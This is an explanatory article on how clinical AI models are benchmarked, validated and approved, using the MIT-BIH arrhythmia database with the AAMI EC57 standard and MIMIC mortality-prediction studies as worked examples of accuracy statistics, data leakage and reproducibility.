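# Shared benchmarks and single studies in the validation and approval of clinical AI

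## Shared tests, single studies and what approval requires

A clinical decision-support model is software that uses patient data to give a clinician or patient a prediction, finding or recommendation. Some detect disease in a retinal photograph or a heart trace. Others run inside a hospital's record system and alert nurses that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In a 2024 survey, 71% of US hospitals reported using predictive models within their electronic health records. Developers can test a model in a study designed for it alone, or on a shared test that uses the same data, question and scoring for every model. Hospitals and regulators then have to judge how far either result applies to new patients.

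Suppose two vendors sell software that detects the same disease, and each reports a sensitivity of 90% from its own study, meaning that the software flagged 90 of every 100 patients who had the disease. Nobody can tell from those two numbers which product is better, because the studies may have differed. One vendor may have recruited patients with advanced disease, whose signs are hard to miss, while the other recruited people at a first screening visit. One may have counted only severe cases as disease. One model may have had laboratory results that the other lacked. One study may have used a biopsy to determine who had the disease, while the other used the agreed reading of several experts. The vendors may even have calculated sensitivity differently, one counting patients and the other counting images.

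The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, described the problem for diagnostic tests in general in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007). A test's estimated accuracy can vary between studies, depending on who took part and on the reference standard, which is the answer the investigators treat as correct. A study that enrols only very healthy and severely ill people overstates the test's accuracy because it leaves out the intermediate cases, which are usually the hardest to diagnose. The FDA calls this spectrum bias, and recruiting more patients of the same sort does not remove it.

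In a single-study evaluation, the investigators choose the data, outcome definition and measures for one model, and nobody reuses them for another. Such studies are common in medicine. In November 2017, the Cochrane Library, a large collection of systematic reviews, held 88 reviews of diagnostic accuracy, 52 of which set out to compare tests. More than two thirds of the primary studies in those reviews had examined only one of the tests being compared (Leeflang and Reitsma, 2018, *Systematic reviews and meta-analyses addressing comparative test accuracy questions*). A reviewer who finds a difference between such studies cannot know whether it comes from the tests or from the patients and settings. Prediction models have also multiplied. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) cites more than 300 for cardiovascular disease and more than 600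 prognostic models for covid-19.

### What a benchmark fixes

A benchmark is a reusable test that fixes the data, the task, the reference answers and the scoring, so that only the model varies. The task is the exact question put to the model, including the patients, the inputs, the timing and the outcome. A baseline is the score of a simple or established method on the same task, and a developer has to beat it before claiming progress.

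Lopez Alcaraz, Bouma and Strodthoff (2024) built a benchmark of this kind for emergency departments in *Enhancing clinical decision support with physiological waveforms*. They note that published sepsis models usually cannot be compared directly because their set-ups differ. Their data come from MIMIC, a public archive of hospital records, and cover 71,098 adults who had an electrocardiogram (ECG) within 90 minutes of arrival. Models must predict 1,428 discharge diagnoses and 15 kinds of deterioration, including cardiac arrest and admission to intensive care. The models may use what staff recorded in the first 90 minutes, such as vital signs, laboratory values and the ECG. The benchmark also fixes the data split, with 18 of 20 parts for training, one for tuning and one for the final score.

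The score is the AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, where 0.5 is chance. Baseline decision trees using routine clinical data averaged 0.837 across the deterioration outcomes. A neural network that also used the raw ECG trace reached 0.912, but this comparison changes both the method and the inputs, so it cannot show how much the trace alone contributes. Adding ECG measurements to the same decision trees raised their score to 0.866, which gives a fairer hint. Because every variant was tested on the same patients and the same question, a reader can at least see where the ambiguity lies, and another team can run the missing comparison.

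A benchmark with a fixed task scores nothing outside that task. Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues (2026), in *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, describe the usual structure as a fixed input, a single response and a reference answer. Two programs might both correctly diagnose a patient with abdominal pain, one by ordering sensible tests in a sensible order and the other after a string of needless scans. A benchmark that scores only the diagnosis would rate them equally, although no clinician would. Construct validity is the question of whether a score measures the ability people take it to measure, and it becomes an acute problem with language models.

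The answer key deserves the same suspicion. In the emergency benchmark the reference answers for diagnosis are the codes in the hospital's own records. A high score therefore means that a model predicts the codes, and where the coding is wrong a correct prediction counts as an error. The FDA makes a related distinction in its 2007 guidance. If investigators compare a new test with something less than a reference standard, it recommends that they report "agreement" and avoid the words sensitivity and specificity, because two tests can agree and both be wrong. (Confusingly, the guidance uses "benchmark" for the comparator itself, whether that is a reference standard or another test.)

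### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

For software that gives a yes or a no, the accuracy measures all come from four counts. True positives (TP) are people with the condition whom the model flags, and false negatives (FN) are those it misses. True negatives (TN) are people without the condition whom it clears, and false positives (FP) are those it flags by mistake. Then:

sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN)

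specificity = TN / (TN + FP)

positive predictive value = TP / (TP + FP)

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the model does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition, which is what a nurse looking at an alert wants to know.

The FDA gives an example with 220 people, 51 of whom have the condition. The test is positive for 44 of the 51, a sensitivity of 86.3%, and negative for 168 of the other 169, a specificity of 99.4%. Of the 45 people who test positive, 44 have the condition, so the positive predictive value is 98%.

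Now take the same test to a population in which 1% of people have the condition, where in the example it was 23%. Among 10,000 people, 100 are ill, and the test flags about 86 of them. Among the 9,900 who are well, it wrongly flags one in 169, or about 59. That makes 145 alerts, of which 86 are right, and the positive predictive value has dropped to about 60% with no change in the test's sensitivity or specificity. In general, with prevalence *p*,

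positive predictive value = sensitivity × *p* / [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

As *p* shrinks, the healthy group grows until even a small error rate produces more false alarms than true ones. A small uncertainty in specificity then means a large uncertainty in the share of alerts that are correct. The 95% confidence interval for the specificity in this example runs from 96.7% to 99.9%. At the lower end, the 9,900 healthy people would produce about 327 false alarms, and only about one alert in five would be correct.

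Investigators who study rare conditions often add positive cases to their data to have enough to analyze. This is reasonable for estimating sensitivity if the added cases resemble the real ones, but the resulting predictive value does not apply to a clinic where the disease is rare. A buyer has to recalculate it using the clinic's own prevalence.

Many models predict a risk between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. The AUROC suits them because it does not require choosing a threshold. However, it depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients, so halving every predicted risk would not change it. Calibration measures how well predicted risks agree with observed frequencies, which the AUROC does not. Among patients given a risk of 20%, about 20 in 100 should have the outcome.

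A model can discriminate well and still be poorly calibrated. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) describe a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. They built it on 2,188 patients and applied it to 38,642 others. Its AUROC was 0.81, and the total number of deaths was within about 1% of the number predicted. But the model overestimated the risk of death for patients whose predicted risk was above 20%. If a hospital reserved a treatment for patients with a predicted risk above 30%, the error would affect the very patients whose treatment depended on the prediction. A benchmark that ranks models by AUROC alone, as the emergency benchmark does for its main measure, would not detect this error.

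### Two models on the same 400 patients

The practical advantage of a shared test shows up in the arithmetic. Let model A have a sensitivity of 85% and model B 88%, and let each vendor have tested its own group of 400 diseased patients. The difference is 3 percentage points. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of differences compatible with the play of chance in who took part, is

0.03 ± 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 400 + 0.88 × 0.12 / 400) = 0.03 ± 0.047

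or 3 points plus or minus 4.7. The interval runs from −1.7 to 7.7 points, so B may be much better than A or slightly worse.

Suppose instead that both models examine the same 400 patients, with these results:

| | B flags | B misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 332 | 8 | 340 |
| A misses | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 352 | 48 | 400 |

The sensitivities are again 85% and 88%. But now the 8 patients whom only A caught and the 20 whom only B caught carry all the information about the difference. Erdoğan and Orekıcı Temel (2016), in *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, give the standard interval for such paired data, which here comes to

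(20 − 8) / 400 ± 1.96 × √(20 + 8 − (20 − 8)² / 400) / 400 = 0.03 ± 0.026

or 3 points plus or minus 2.6. This interval runs from 0.4 to 5.6 points and leaves B ahead. McNemar's test, a significance test that *Biostatistics*, a guide to two-by-two tables, explains, uses nothing except the disagreements: (20 − 8)² / (20 + 8) = 5.1, which chance alone would match or exceed about 2% of the time if the two models were equally sensitive.

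Pairing narrows the interval because some patients are hard for any model. If each vendor recruits separately, a run of hard cases in A's group makes A look weak. Testing both models on the same patients avoids this, because the hard cases lower both scores and cancel out when one score is subtracted from the other. The 372 patients on whom A and B gave the same answer add nothing to the uncertainty about which is better. With separate groups, each vendor would need about 1,350 diseased patients instead of 400 to get an interval this narrow.

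A study gains more from pairing when the two models miss more of the same patients. If their misses were independent, one would expect them to disagree on about 94 patients instead of 28, and the paired interval would be as wide as the unpaired one. A benchmark therefore has to keep the result for each patient to allow a paired comparison, because nobody can recover the 8 and 20 disagreements from a leaderboard that shows only 85% and 88%.

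Small test sets remain a problem even with pairing. Erdoğan and Orekıcı Temel apply the interval to a comparison of two skin tests for allergy. Among 122 patients sensitive to nickel, the difference in sensitivity was 16.4 points, with an interval from 8.7 to 24.1. Only eight patients were sensitive to lanolin alcohol, and the interval for them ran from −10.4 to 35.4. In simulation studies that they review, this simple formula was also unreliable in samples of about 15, and several of those studies favor other methods at that size.

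A second benefit of a shared test is that it compares both products on the same patients and against the same reference standard. The margin of plus or minus 4.7 points holds only if the two vendors drew their patients from the same population and used the same reference standard. If they did not, the true uncertainty is larger by an unknown amount. Leeflang and Reitsma therefore want comparisons to rest on studies that give both tests to the same patients against the same reference standard, but they caution that patients who undergo two tests may be an unusual group, and that giving everyone every scan may be impractical or unethical. Software mostly avoids these problems because a hospital can run a second model on a stored image or record without doing anything more to the patient.

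### Internal, external and local validation

The model that does best in a fair comparison may not work elsewhere. Researchers who build prediction models call any test of how well a model predicts "validation", and they sort these tests by where the patients come from.

Internal validation tests a model on data from the same source as the data used to build it. Developers should do at least this, because a model can fit chance patterns in its own data. Collins and colleagues showed this with records of 20,207 trauma patients. They drew samples of different sizes, built a model on each to predict death from four clinical predictors and ten noise variables, and scored each model on the same patients used to build it. A model built on all the data had an AUROC of 0.815. In small samples, the apparent AUROC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1.

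External validation tests a finished model, without refitting it, on patients from a place or period not used to build it. Riley and colleagues insist that the patients, the inputs and the moment of prediction match those of real use. For example, a model that guides a decision before surgery must not use anything measured during the operation. Convenient data often do not meet these requirements. UK Biobank, a large research cohort, recruited only people aged 40 to 69, so testing a model on it leaves the model's performance in younger and older patients unknown. External validation is also uncommon. A September 2026 review of health AI, *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, recorded external or multicentre validation in only 15 (5.5%) of the publications in its core set.

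A successful test at one hospital does not show that a model will work at another. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) explain in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that patient populations and measurement procedures vary between places and change over time. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues go further in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*. They propose replacing external validation with local validation, in which each hospital tests a model on its own patients before switching it on and at intervals afterwards. For the first test, a hospital can use past records or run the model silently, storing its predictions without showing them to staff and later comparing them with what happened. They argue that patients and care differ so much between Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai that if a model predicting readmission worked equally well in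 all three, that result would itself need explaining.

The argument is strong for models whose inputs reflect how a hospital works, such as the timing of orders and tests. It is weaker as a case for dropping external validation. A small hospital may see few cases. If it has 40 diseased patients and the model catches 36, the 95% interval for sensitivity runs from about 77% to 96%, too wide to distinguish a good product from a mediocre one. And if a thousand hospitals each tested one product on their own patients, the result would be a thousand single-study evaluations that are hard to compare. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications*, also from September 2026, takes a more moderate position that seems right. A tool for one institution can rely on local tests followed by a silent trial, and validation across institutions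 becomes important when the tool will be used elsewhere.

The same benchmark can provide an internal, external or nearly local validation, so a reader needs to know where a model was built to interpret its score. A team that trains a model on the emergency benchmark's training patients and scores it on the final part has done an internal validation, since all the patients come from one archive. For this reason, Collins and colleagues object to calling the two parts of a randomly split dataset independent. If a company tests a finished product trained elsewhere on the same final part, the validation is external. For the hospital whose records fill the archive, that test comes close to a local validation, as long as care there has not changed since the records were collected.

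### Verification, validation and approval

Device engineers and regulators use "validation" in a different sense and pair it with verification. Verification means checking that the software meets its specification, while validation means checking that it is fit for its intended use, which is the manufacturer's statement of what the device does, for whom and in what setting. A specification might require a sepsis model to read each new laboratory result within a minute and to alert staff when the predicted risk passes 0.6. Engineers can verify both without knowing whether the alerts are correct. To validate the model, they check whether the alerts are accurate enough, in the patients and wards the manufacturer names, to serve the stated purpose. WCG, a clinical research company, points out in a commentary on FDA guidance that machine-learning developers often use "validation" to mean tuning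 a model.

The Johner Institute's *Clinical evaluation of software*, a consultancy's advice to device makers, lists unit, integration and system tests under verification. Under validation it lists tests on reference databases and previously collected patient data, where a benchmark would fit. Both kinds of test are meant to prove technical performance, and the consultancy treats proof of clinical performance as a further step. Under the FDA's 2007 guidance, claims of sensitivity and specificity from archived specimens may be appropriate if the specimens represent the intended patients, with and without the condition and including unclear cases. The same requirement applies to any benchmark made from stored records. The guidance also recommends testing the final version of a device with several trained users under a range of working conditions, which stored records cannot reproduce.

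Approval is a legal decision about one product. Here it means any permission to sell a device, whether a US clearance, a US authorization or a European certificate. An approved product has a manufacturer, a version and an intended use, and the regulator judges the evidence against that use. Collins and colleagues complain that people wrongly read "validated" as a sign of approval, when many models that have had some form of validation still predict poorly. Conversely, a buyer may mistake approval for proof that a product is better than its rivals. Approval doesn't require such proof unless the regulator asks for a comparison.

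Approval routes differ by country. The FDA regulates only some health AI software as medical devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, and it can clear a new device by comparing it with one already on the market. In the European Union, manufacturers need a certificate for many devices, and European Commission guidance treats technical and clinical performance separately.

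In August 2026 the FDA put forward for discussion a two-part evaluation of devices built on generative AI, with benchmarking followed by clinical confirmation. Lenz (2026) remarked in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the two parts essentially describe verification and validation. The match is loose, because a benchmark on representative patients with a sound reference standard tests more than whether the software meets its specification, while one made of examination questions may test neither the specification nor the intended use. So for each kind of model, from heartbeat detectors to language models, one has to ask whether a benchmark can prove that the software meets its specification, provide evidence that it is fit for its intended use, or give sufficient grounds for letting a company sell it.

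## Shared heart recordings in standards for arrhythmia detectors

An arrhythmia detector is software that finds the heartbeats in an electrocardiogram and identifies abnormal beats and rhythms. Developers of these detectors had a public benchmark decades before most of clinical AI did, and some manufacturers still cite results on it when they ask the FDA for permission to sell. The benchmark's recordings come mainly from the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Boston's Beth Israel Hospital produced together, and the American Heart Association (AHA) database.

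### Two collections of labeled heartbeats

In the mid-1970s the MIT group was building some of the first microcomputer instruments for monitoring heart rhythm. According to *A Brief History* from PhysioNet, the online archive that grew out of the project, the group saw a need for shared, well-described recordings on which people could compare algorithms objectively. The group also used the recordings to develop its own algorithms, and government and industry paid part of the cost, according to the foreword reprinted in PhysioNet's *MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database Directory*. The group released the database in 1980 after five years of work. In *The impact of the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database*, two of its creators, Moody and Mark (2001), describe it as the first generally available test material for arrhythmia detectors and say about 500 sites worldwide have used it.

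PhysioNet's *Introduction* to the database describes how the group chose the recordings. It started from more than 4,000 long tapes made by patients' portable recorders between 1975 and 1979, about 60% of them from inpatients. The group used a table of random numbers to pick 23 tapes and a half-hour segment from each, rejecting a segment only if neither of its two signals was good enough for an expert to read. It then chose another 25 recordings by hand to include rare but clinically important rhythms. It picked some of these because they seemed likely to confuse a detector. The 48 recordings come from 47 people because recordings 201 and 202 are from the same man.

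A simple detector first marked every beat it found as normal. The group printed each recording twice, on 150 feet of chart paper, and gave the copies to two cardiologists, who independently added beats the detector had missed, deleted false ones and relabeled the abnormal ones. A program then compared the two sets of labels beat by beat and printed a new chart that highlighted every disagreement. Reviewers settled each one by consensus.

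The result was about 109,000 beat labels, which have proved largely accurate. By June 2010 users and maintainers had found 23 individual errors, or one in about 4,700. That count excludes a larger mistake in recording 214, where every beat with left bundle branch block, a conduction fault, was originally labeled "normal". The labels for whole rhythms have changed more. In 2005 the maintainers relabeled many episodes of atrial fibrillation in recording 222 as atrial flutter, so detectors tested before and after that change were scored against slightly different labels.

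The AHA database, available since 1982, has 80 recordings of 35 minutes each, and expert cardiologists labeled the beats in these too. It concentrates on ventricular ectopic beats, extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers. The recordings fall into eight groups of ten, ranging from patients with no such beats to patients with ventricular fibrillation, in which the lower chambers quiver instead of pumping.

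### From recordings to a score

A benchmark needs counting rules as well as a database, because two teams can use the same recordings and count differently. Khalaf, an engineer at the University of Babylon, found that 71% of the beat-detection methods in a review had used the wrong number of beats from the MIT-BIH database. The database's label files mix heartbeat labels with notes on rhythm and signal quality, and researchers had counted some of the notes as beats.

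The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), a US standards body, set the counting rules in 1987 and revised them in the standard EC57. The working group for the 1998 edition included manufacturers and FDA staff, and Moody co-chaired it. The procedure below comes from that edition, AAMI's *Testing and reporting performance results of cardiac rhythm and ST-segment measurement algorithms* (1999).

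A manufacturer first selects the databases that match its claims. It must test every arrhythmia detector on the AHA and MIT-BIH recordings and on 12 recordings that test resistance to noise. If it claims that its software recognizes ventricular fibrillation, it must also use 35 recordings from Creighton University. A manufacturer that uses any recording from a database must report on all of them, so it cannot drop the hard ones. The exception is six recordings from patients with pacemakers, two in the AHA database and four in the MIT-BIH database, because the tapes did not capture the pacemaker's pulses faithfully. Manufacturers of devices designed to read such tapes still report on the six, but the totals always exclude them, leaving 78 AHA and 44 MIT-BIH recordings.

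The software receives each recording from beginning to end, and nobody may correct its output. AAMI forbids corrections because an operator who could edit the results could get a perfect score with almost any device, and the test would then measure the operator's persistence. The first five minutes of each recording are a learning period and do not count toward the score.

A program then compares the software's beats with the cardiologists' labels, pairing those no more than 150 milliseconds apart. An unpaired label counts as a missed beat, and an unpaired detection counts as a false detection. The comparison excludes stretches of ventricular fibrillation because they contain no distinct beats to pair, and separate statistics cover them.

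Finally, the program sorts the pairs by type. EC57 has five types: normal, supraventricular ectopic (an extra beat that starts above the lower chambers), ventricular ectopic, fusion of a ventricular and a normal beat, and a group for paced and unclassifiable beats. The normal type includes beats with bundle branch block, so the mislabeled beats in recording 214 would not have changed a score.

The required statistics include sensitivity and positive predictive value, which AAMI calls positive predictivity. There is no specificity for beat detection, since nobody can count the moments at which a heartbeat did not happen. For ventricular ectopic beats the formulas are:

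sensitivity = ventricular beats labeled ventricular by the software / all ventricular beats

positive predictivity = ventricular beats labeled ventricular / (ventricular beats + normal beats + supraventricular beats + false detections, all labeled ventricular)

Fusion beats and unclassifiable beats that the software labels ventricular count neither for nor against it.

AAMI illustrates the report with invented results. On one recording, the software detects 99.68% of all beats and correctly labels 27 of the 29 ventricular ones, a sensitivity of 93.1%. But it also labels 78 normal beats and 39 false detections as ventricular, so its positive predictivity is 27 / (27 + 78 + 39), or 18.75%, meaning about four in five of its ventricular labels are wrong.

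The manufacturer reports these figures for each recording and for the whole database. Most totals give every beat equal weight, because a single error can greatly change an average over recordings. In the same invented table, one recording has one true ventricular beat and one false alarm, which makes its positive predictivity 50%. But with equal weight, a few patients with thousands of ectopic beats can dominate the total, and AAMI considers the spread across recordings a somewhat better guide to how the software will do on a new patient. Further statistics cover pairs and longer runs of ventricular beats. The manufacturer must also report how long the software stopped analyzing, for instance because of noise, and how many beats it missed in that time.

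### Reporting without a pass mark

EC57 has no pass mark. AAMI states that it is not a performance standard, so a manufacturer can follow it fully and still report poor results. AAMI reaffirmed the current edition, *Testing and reporting performance results of cardiac rhythm and ST segment measurement* (2012), in 2020 and describes its purpose in the same words as in 1998. The FDA added this edition to its list of recognized standards in January 2014, in the notice *Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997* (2014). Manufacturers can therefore choose to declare conformity with it to meet part of the requirements for an application.

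The international counterpart is the International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 60601-2-47. The second edition (IEC, 2012) covers recorders that patients wear during daily life, including their hardware, but excludes devices that do not record and analyze continuously. Its tests of analysis software use the same public databases and the same kind of beat-by-beat comparison. It sets minimal performance requirements for automatic analysis, but the draft standard that will incorporate both it and EC57 has no pass–fail criteria for the accuracy of that analysis. Young and Schmid (2021), who helped write the draft, explain the omission in *The New ISO/IEC Standard for Automated ECG Interpretation*, arguing that how accurate the analysis needs to be depends on its intended use.

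AAMI similarly argues that because a doctor has to review the output anyway, what counts as acceptable depends on how much checking that doctor is willing to do. This is reasonable for software that scans a day of tape for a technician, but less so for a bedside alarm, because there may be nobody else to catch an event it misses.

Without a pass mark, the FDA can clear software that misses more than a tenth of ventricular ectopic beats. *MONEBO AUTOMATED ECG ANALYSIS AND INTERPRETATION SOFTWARE LIBRARY, VERSION 3.0*, a summary of one clearance file by the consultancy Innolitics, gives results on the AHA and MIT-BIH databases and a third collection. The software found between 99.45% and 99.56% of all heartbeats, but between 81.79% and 87.03% of ventricular ectopic beats. All the evidence came from bench tests. The FDA also required no clinical study for a GE product described in Innolitics'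 *EK12 V2 Algorithm*. The evidence for that product included compliance with EC57.

Much less information is public for other clearances. Medicalgorithmics, a Polish company, obtained one in May 2025 for cloud-based arrhythmia software. Innolitics' *DeepRhythmAI* (2025) lists the acceptance criterion as testing under EC57 and IEC 60601-2-47, which it calls recognized consensus standards. But Innolitics notes that the public summary gives no numerical thresholds or scores and states only that performance was acceptable. Reporting required by a standard is of little use to buyers who can see only such a summary.

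### Beats from one patient on both sides of a split

Early detectors followed rules that engineers wrote by hand. A model that learns from examples needs training data, and many researchers have taken it from the same 48 recordings. This risks data leakage, in which information from the test cases reaches the model during training and inflates its score.

If a team pools the 109,000 beats and randomly assigns 80% to training, about 1,800 of each recording's roughly 2,300 beats go into training and the rest into the test. For a test beat, there is then a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) that at least one of the two adjacent beats is in the training data. Consecutive beats from one heart, recorded by the same electrodes, look very similar. The model can therefore do well by matching each test beat to the patient it came from, which doesn't help with patients outside the training data.

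De Chazal, O'Dwyer and Reilly (2004), in *Automatic classification of heartbeats using ECG morphology and heartbeat interval features*, divided the 44 recordings without paced beats into two sets of 22, each with about 50,000 beats. They developed their classifier on one set and tested it on the other, and later researchers widely adopted this split. For ventricular ectopic beats, the classifier's sensitivity was 77.7% and its positive predictivity 81.9%. Supraventricular ectopic beats, which often have nearly the same shape as normal ones, were harder to classify. The classifier found 75.9% of them, but only 38.5% of the beats it labelled as supraventricular ectopic were labelled correctly.

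Scores on random splits are often far higher, commonly above 99%. Part of the gap comes from leakage and part from the choice of measure. Accuracy over all beats makes any model look good here, because about nine in ten beats in the 44 recordings are normal. A program that labeled every beat normal would be about 90% accurate without detecting a single arrhythmia. *High quality ECG dataset based on MIT-BIH recordings for improved heartbeats classification* (2024) reports an accuracy of 99.24% on beats from all 48 recordings. Such a figure can't be interpreted without knowing whether the split kept each patient's beats together and how the model did on the rare types. To measure the effect of leakage alone, a team would have to run one model under both kinds of split and compare the same statistics.

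Even the 2004 split has a slight leak between its two halves. It divides the data by recording, not by patient, and puts recording 201 in the development half and 202 in the test half, although both come from the same man. One patient in 43 will not have changed the result much, but the error shows how easily careful people can miss leakage.

A manufacturer that follows EC57 has to report results on all 44 recordings, so splitting them by patient does not solve the problem either. If the manufacturer trained its model on any of them, the score includes patients from the training data. To avoid this, it would have to train on other data and keep the whole MIT-BIH database for testing.

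### Why old tapes remain in the standard

For most purposes, the number of people in the database matters more than its 109,000 beats. Suppose a detector fails on a waveform that one patient in 50 has. A random sample of 43 people, the number left without the pacemaker recordings, would include no such patient about 42% of the time (0.98⁴³), and the fault would go unnoticed. The group chose half of the recordings for their rare rhythms, which helps with the rhythms it thought of. But this also makes the mix of patients unlike that of any clinic, so the positive predictivity measured on these recordings does not carry over to clinical use. Some rhythms are still scarce. AAMI counts only three MIT-BIH recordings with junctional rhythms, which start near the junction between the upper and lower chambers, and doubts that anyone can measure accuracy on related problems with samples of this size.

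The recording equipment is another limitation. The tapes introduced a delay of up to 40 milliseconds between the two signals, and small variations in tape speed left artifacts that PhysioNet attributes to particular recorder parts. AAMI warns that the databases lack a representative sample of the noise in ordinary clinical signals and calls the resulting scores "uncertain indicators" of performance in clinical settings.

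PhysioNet's *MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database* has offered all the labels, which serve as the test's answers, free online since 1999 and all the signals since 2005. Developers can therefore adjust their software until it does well on these particular patients. A hidden test set would prevent this because developers would never see its data.

EC57 also tests the algorithm and not the system around it, so its beat-by-beat scores would not reveal a failure to transmit alerts. Philips had to correct the software of an outpatient heart-monitoring service after it failed to transmit alerts for atrial fibrillation and ventricular tachycardia, a failure that contributed to two deaths and 109 injuries. Karpurapu, Guo and colleagues mention the case in their 2026 paper, *Data-hugging shields proprietary AI models from research that could disprove them*.

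Young and Schmid know these objections and would still keep old test sets. They write mainly about collections for the standard 12-lead ECG but add that the same limits and principles apply to arrhythmia software. They argue that no newer database is both public and labeled carefully enough for a standard, and that the existing ones are the only way to compare algorithms uniformly. Both men work for ECG manufacturers, which have an interest in keeping a familiar test, but they also call for new datasets and for companies to disclose how they validated their products.

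The old recordings work well for a narrower purpose that is close to verification. Anyone can repeat the test, a manufacturer can check that an update has not made its software worse, and a detector that performs poorly on them has a problem worth explaining. But a good score is weak evidence that a detector suits a particular group of patients, and manufacturers also test on their own data.

### Wearable devices and closed data

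Those private test sets can be much larger than any public one. VitalConnect, which makes wearable patches, received clearance for its arrhythmia software in April 2025. According to Innolitics' *VitalRhythm* (2025), the test set held 22,034 labeled episodes from 3,309 patients, about 70 times as many people as the MIT-BIH database. The software had to score at least 95% on each measure for atrial fibrillation and flutter, and it reached 99.9% sensitivity and specificity. Innolitics notes that Medicalgorithmics also validated its product on its own database of recordings from the intended patients, some made with single-lead patches.

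Such data come from current devices and cover enough patients to reveal uncommon failures, which addresses several of the complaints about the old tapes. But each company has chosen its own patients and labels, so these are single-study evaluations, and using the same scoring method does not make their results comparable.

The successor standard will not close this gap for every device. The draft of IEC 80601-2-86, on which European standards bodies took public comments from July to September 2026, covers watches and patches that record an ECG for medical purposes. It excludes devices that rely only on other signals, such as heart rate monitors with a light sensor (IEC, 2026). Many watches use such a sensor for photoplethysmography (PPG), which shines light into the skin and tracks the pulse by the changing amount of blood. Software can look for atrial fibrillation in the PPG signal.

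Karpurapu and colleagues complain that outsiders cannot check companies' claims about this software. Apple reported extensive results on atrial fibrillation to the FDA, but the data are private, and no public PPG collection comes close in size and quality. The problem extends beyond watches. They cite a review of 1,342 studies of AI in critical care, 85% of which did not make their data available.

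Karpurapu and colleagues could not test the claim about atrial fibrillation, so they tested Apple researchers' claim that a model could estimate a person's age from PPG with an average error of about 2.9 years. They trained comparable models on recordings from 170,624 people in UK Biobank. Their best model had an average error of 5.24 years, compared with 6.98 years from guessing the average age for everyone. They conclude that Apple's figure may not be biologically plausible.

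The experiment does not support a claim that strong. UK Biobank stored a single pulse of 100 data points from each person's finger, whereas Apple had wrist recordings spanning up to three years, so Apple's model may have had more information to use. Apple's study was also open to adults of any age, while UK Biobank was not. The experiment is much better evidence for the complaint itself, because only Apple can run the test that would settle the discrepancy.

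Without a shared rule on noisy recordings, a company could leave them out and report almost perfect accuracy, because atrial fibrillation is easy to detect in a clean signal. Noisy recordings may be a large share of the total. In one independent evaluation that Karpurapu and colleagues cite, the Apple Watch could not classify 27.9% of the ECGs it received. EC57 deals with this by requiring manufacturers to use the whole test period and report how long their software was shut down, but there is no equivalent rule for PPG.

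Karpurapu and colleagues propose a few carefully maintained public datasets and a testing platform, modeled on the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has tested vendors' face recognition software since 1996. The platform could test a product without requiring the company to publish its training data. Someone would still have to collect thousands of wrist recordings with simultaneous reference ECGs and pay cardiologists to label them, as MIT and Beth Israel did for ECG recordings from 47 people.

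## The MIMIC benchmarks for predictions from hospital records

The recordings in the MIT-BIH database were cut to length and had every beat labeled before release. Hospital records lack this preparation, so a researcher predicting deaths in intensive care has to decide which admissions to include, how many hours of data the model may use and which deaths count. Each decision changes the score. Researchers using MIMIC, the archive behind the emergency benchmark described earlier, had the same raw records, but each team had to make these decisions for itself.

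MIMIC stands for Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care. Its third version, MIMIC-III, covers more than 50,000 admissions to the intensive care units (ICUs) of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2001 and 2012. Roger Mark, who helped create the arrhythmia database, also worked on MIMIC.

### Rebuilding 28 studies from one archive

Johnson, Pollard and Mark (2017), in *Reproducibility in critical care*, tried to rebuild the patient groups for 38 experiments from 28 published studies that had used MIMIC to predict death. For each experiment, they used the paper's description of its patients to select a matching group from MIMIC-III. They then trained two standard models on that group: logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs to produce a risk, and gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. In half of the experiments, the rebuilt sample was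 at least 25% larger or smaller than the reported one, and the largest gap was 11,767 patients.

Some of the mismatch comes from the method. Many of the studies had used the previous version of the archive, which differs slightly, and Johnson and colleagues did not ask anyone for missing details because they wanted to know whether the published descriptions were sufficient. Mostly they weren't, and only 3 of the 28 papers had open code. One study, which its author had described at length in a doctoral thesis, produced one of the closest matches in sample size, 10,696 against a reported 10,066. Even there, 6.35% of the rebuilt group died within the study's time limit, compared with a reported 17.0%.

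The team ran the same two models on every group, so its results also show how much the definition of a group affects performance. One rebuilt group of 28,795 patients included nearly all adults. Of these, 12.7% died in the hospital, and gradient boosting had an AUROC of 0.907 using data from the first 24 hours. Another study had kept only patients with no missing data. Applying that rule left 20,961 patients, of whom 17.9% died, and the AUROC fell to 0.866 with the same kind of model and the same 24-hour window. Staff measure sicker patients more often, so the rule probably removed many patients whom a model could easily identify as likely to survive.

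The time window has a similar effect. For one group of 11,648, gradient boosting scored 0.906 with one day of data and 0.931 with three. A longer window contains more information, but for patients who die early it can also include their last hours. One study had used data from the entire stay, by which time a prediction is too late to be useful. Gradient boosting scored 0.982 on a rebuilt version of that study's group.

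The score also depends on which outcome is predicted. In a group of 28,172, using the first 12 hours of data, gradient boosting scored 0.885 for death in the hospital and 0.845 for death up to a year after discharge. Authors do not always say which deaths they counted. The study that used the entire stay reported that 12.1% of its patients died within a year of discharge, but the figure in the rebuilt group was 24.6%. The difference is almost exactly the share who died in the hospital, so the study probably left those patients out. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the exclusion may have seemed too obvious to state.

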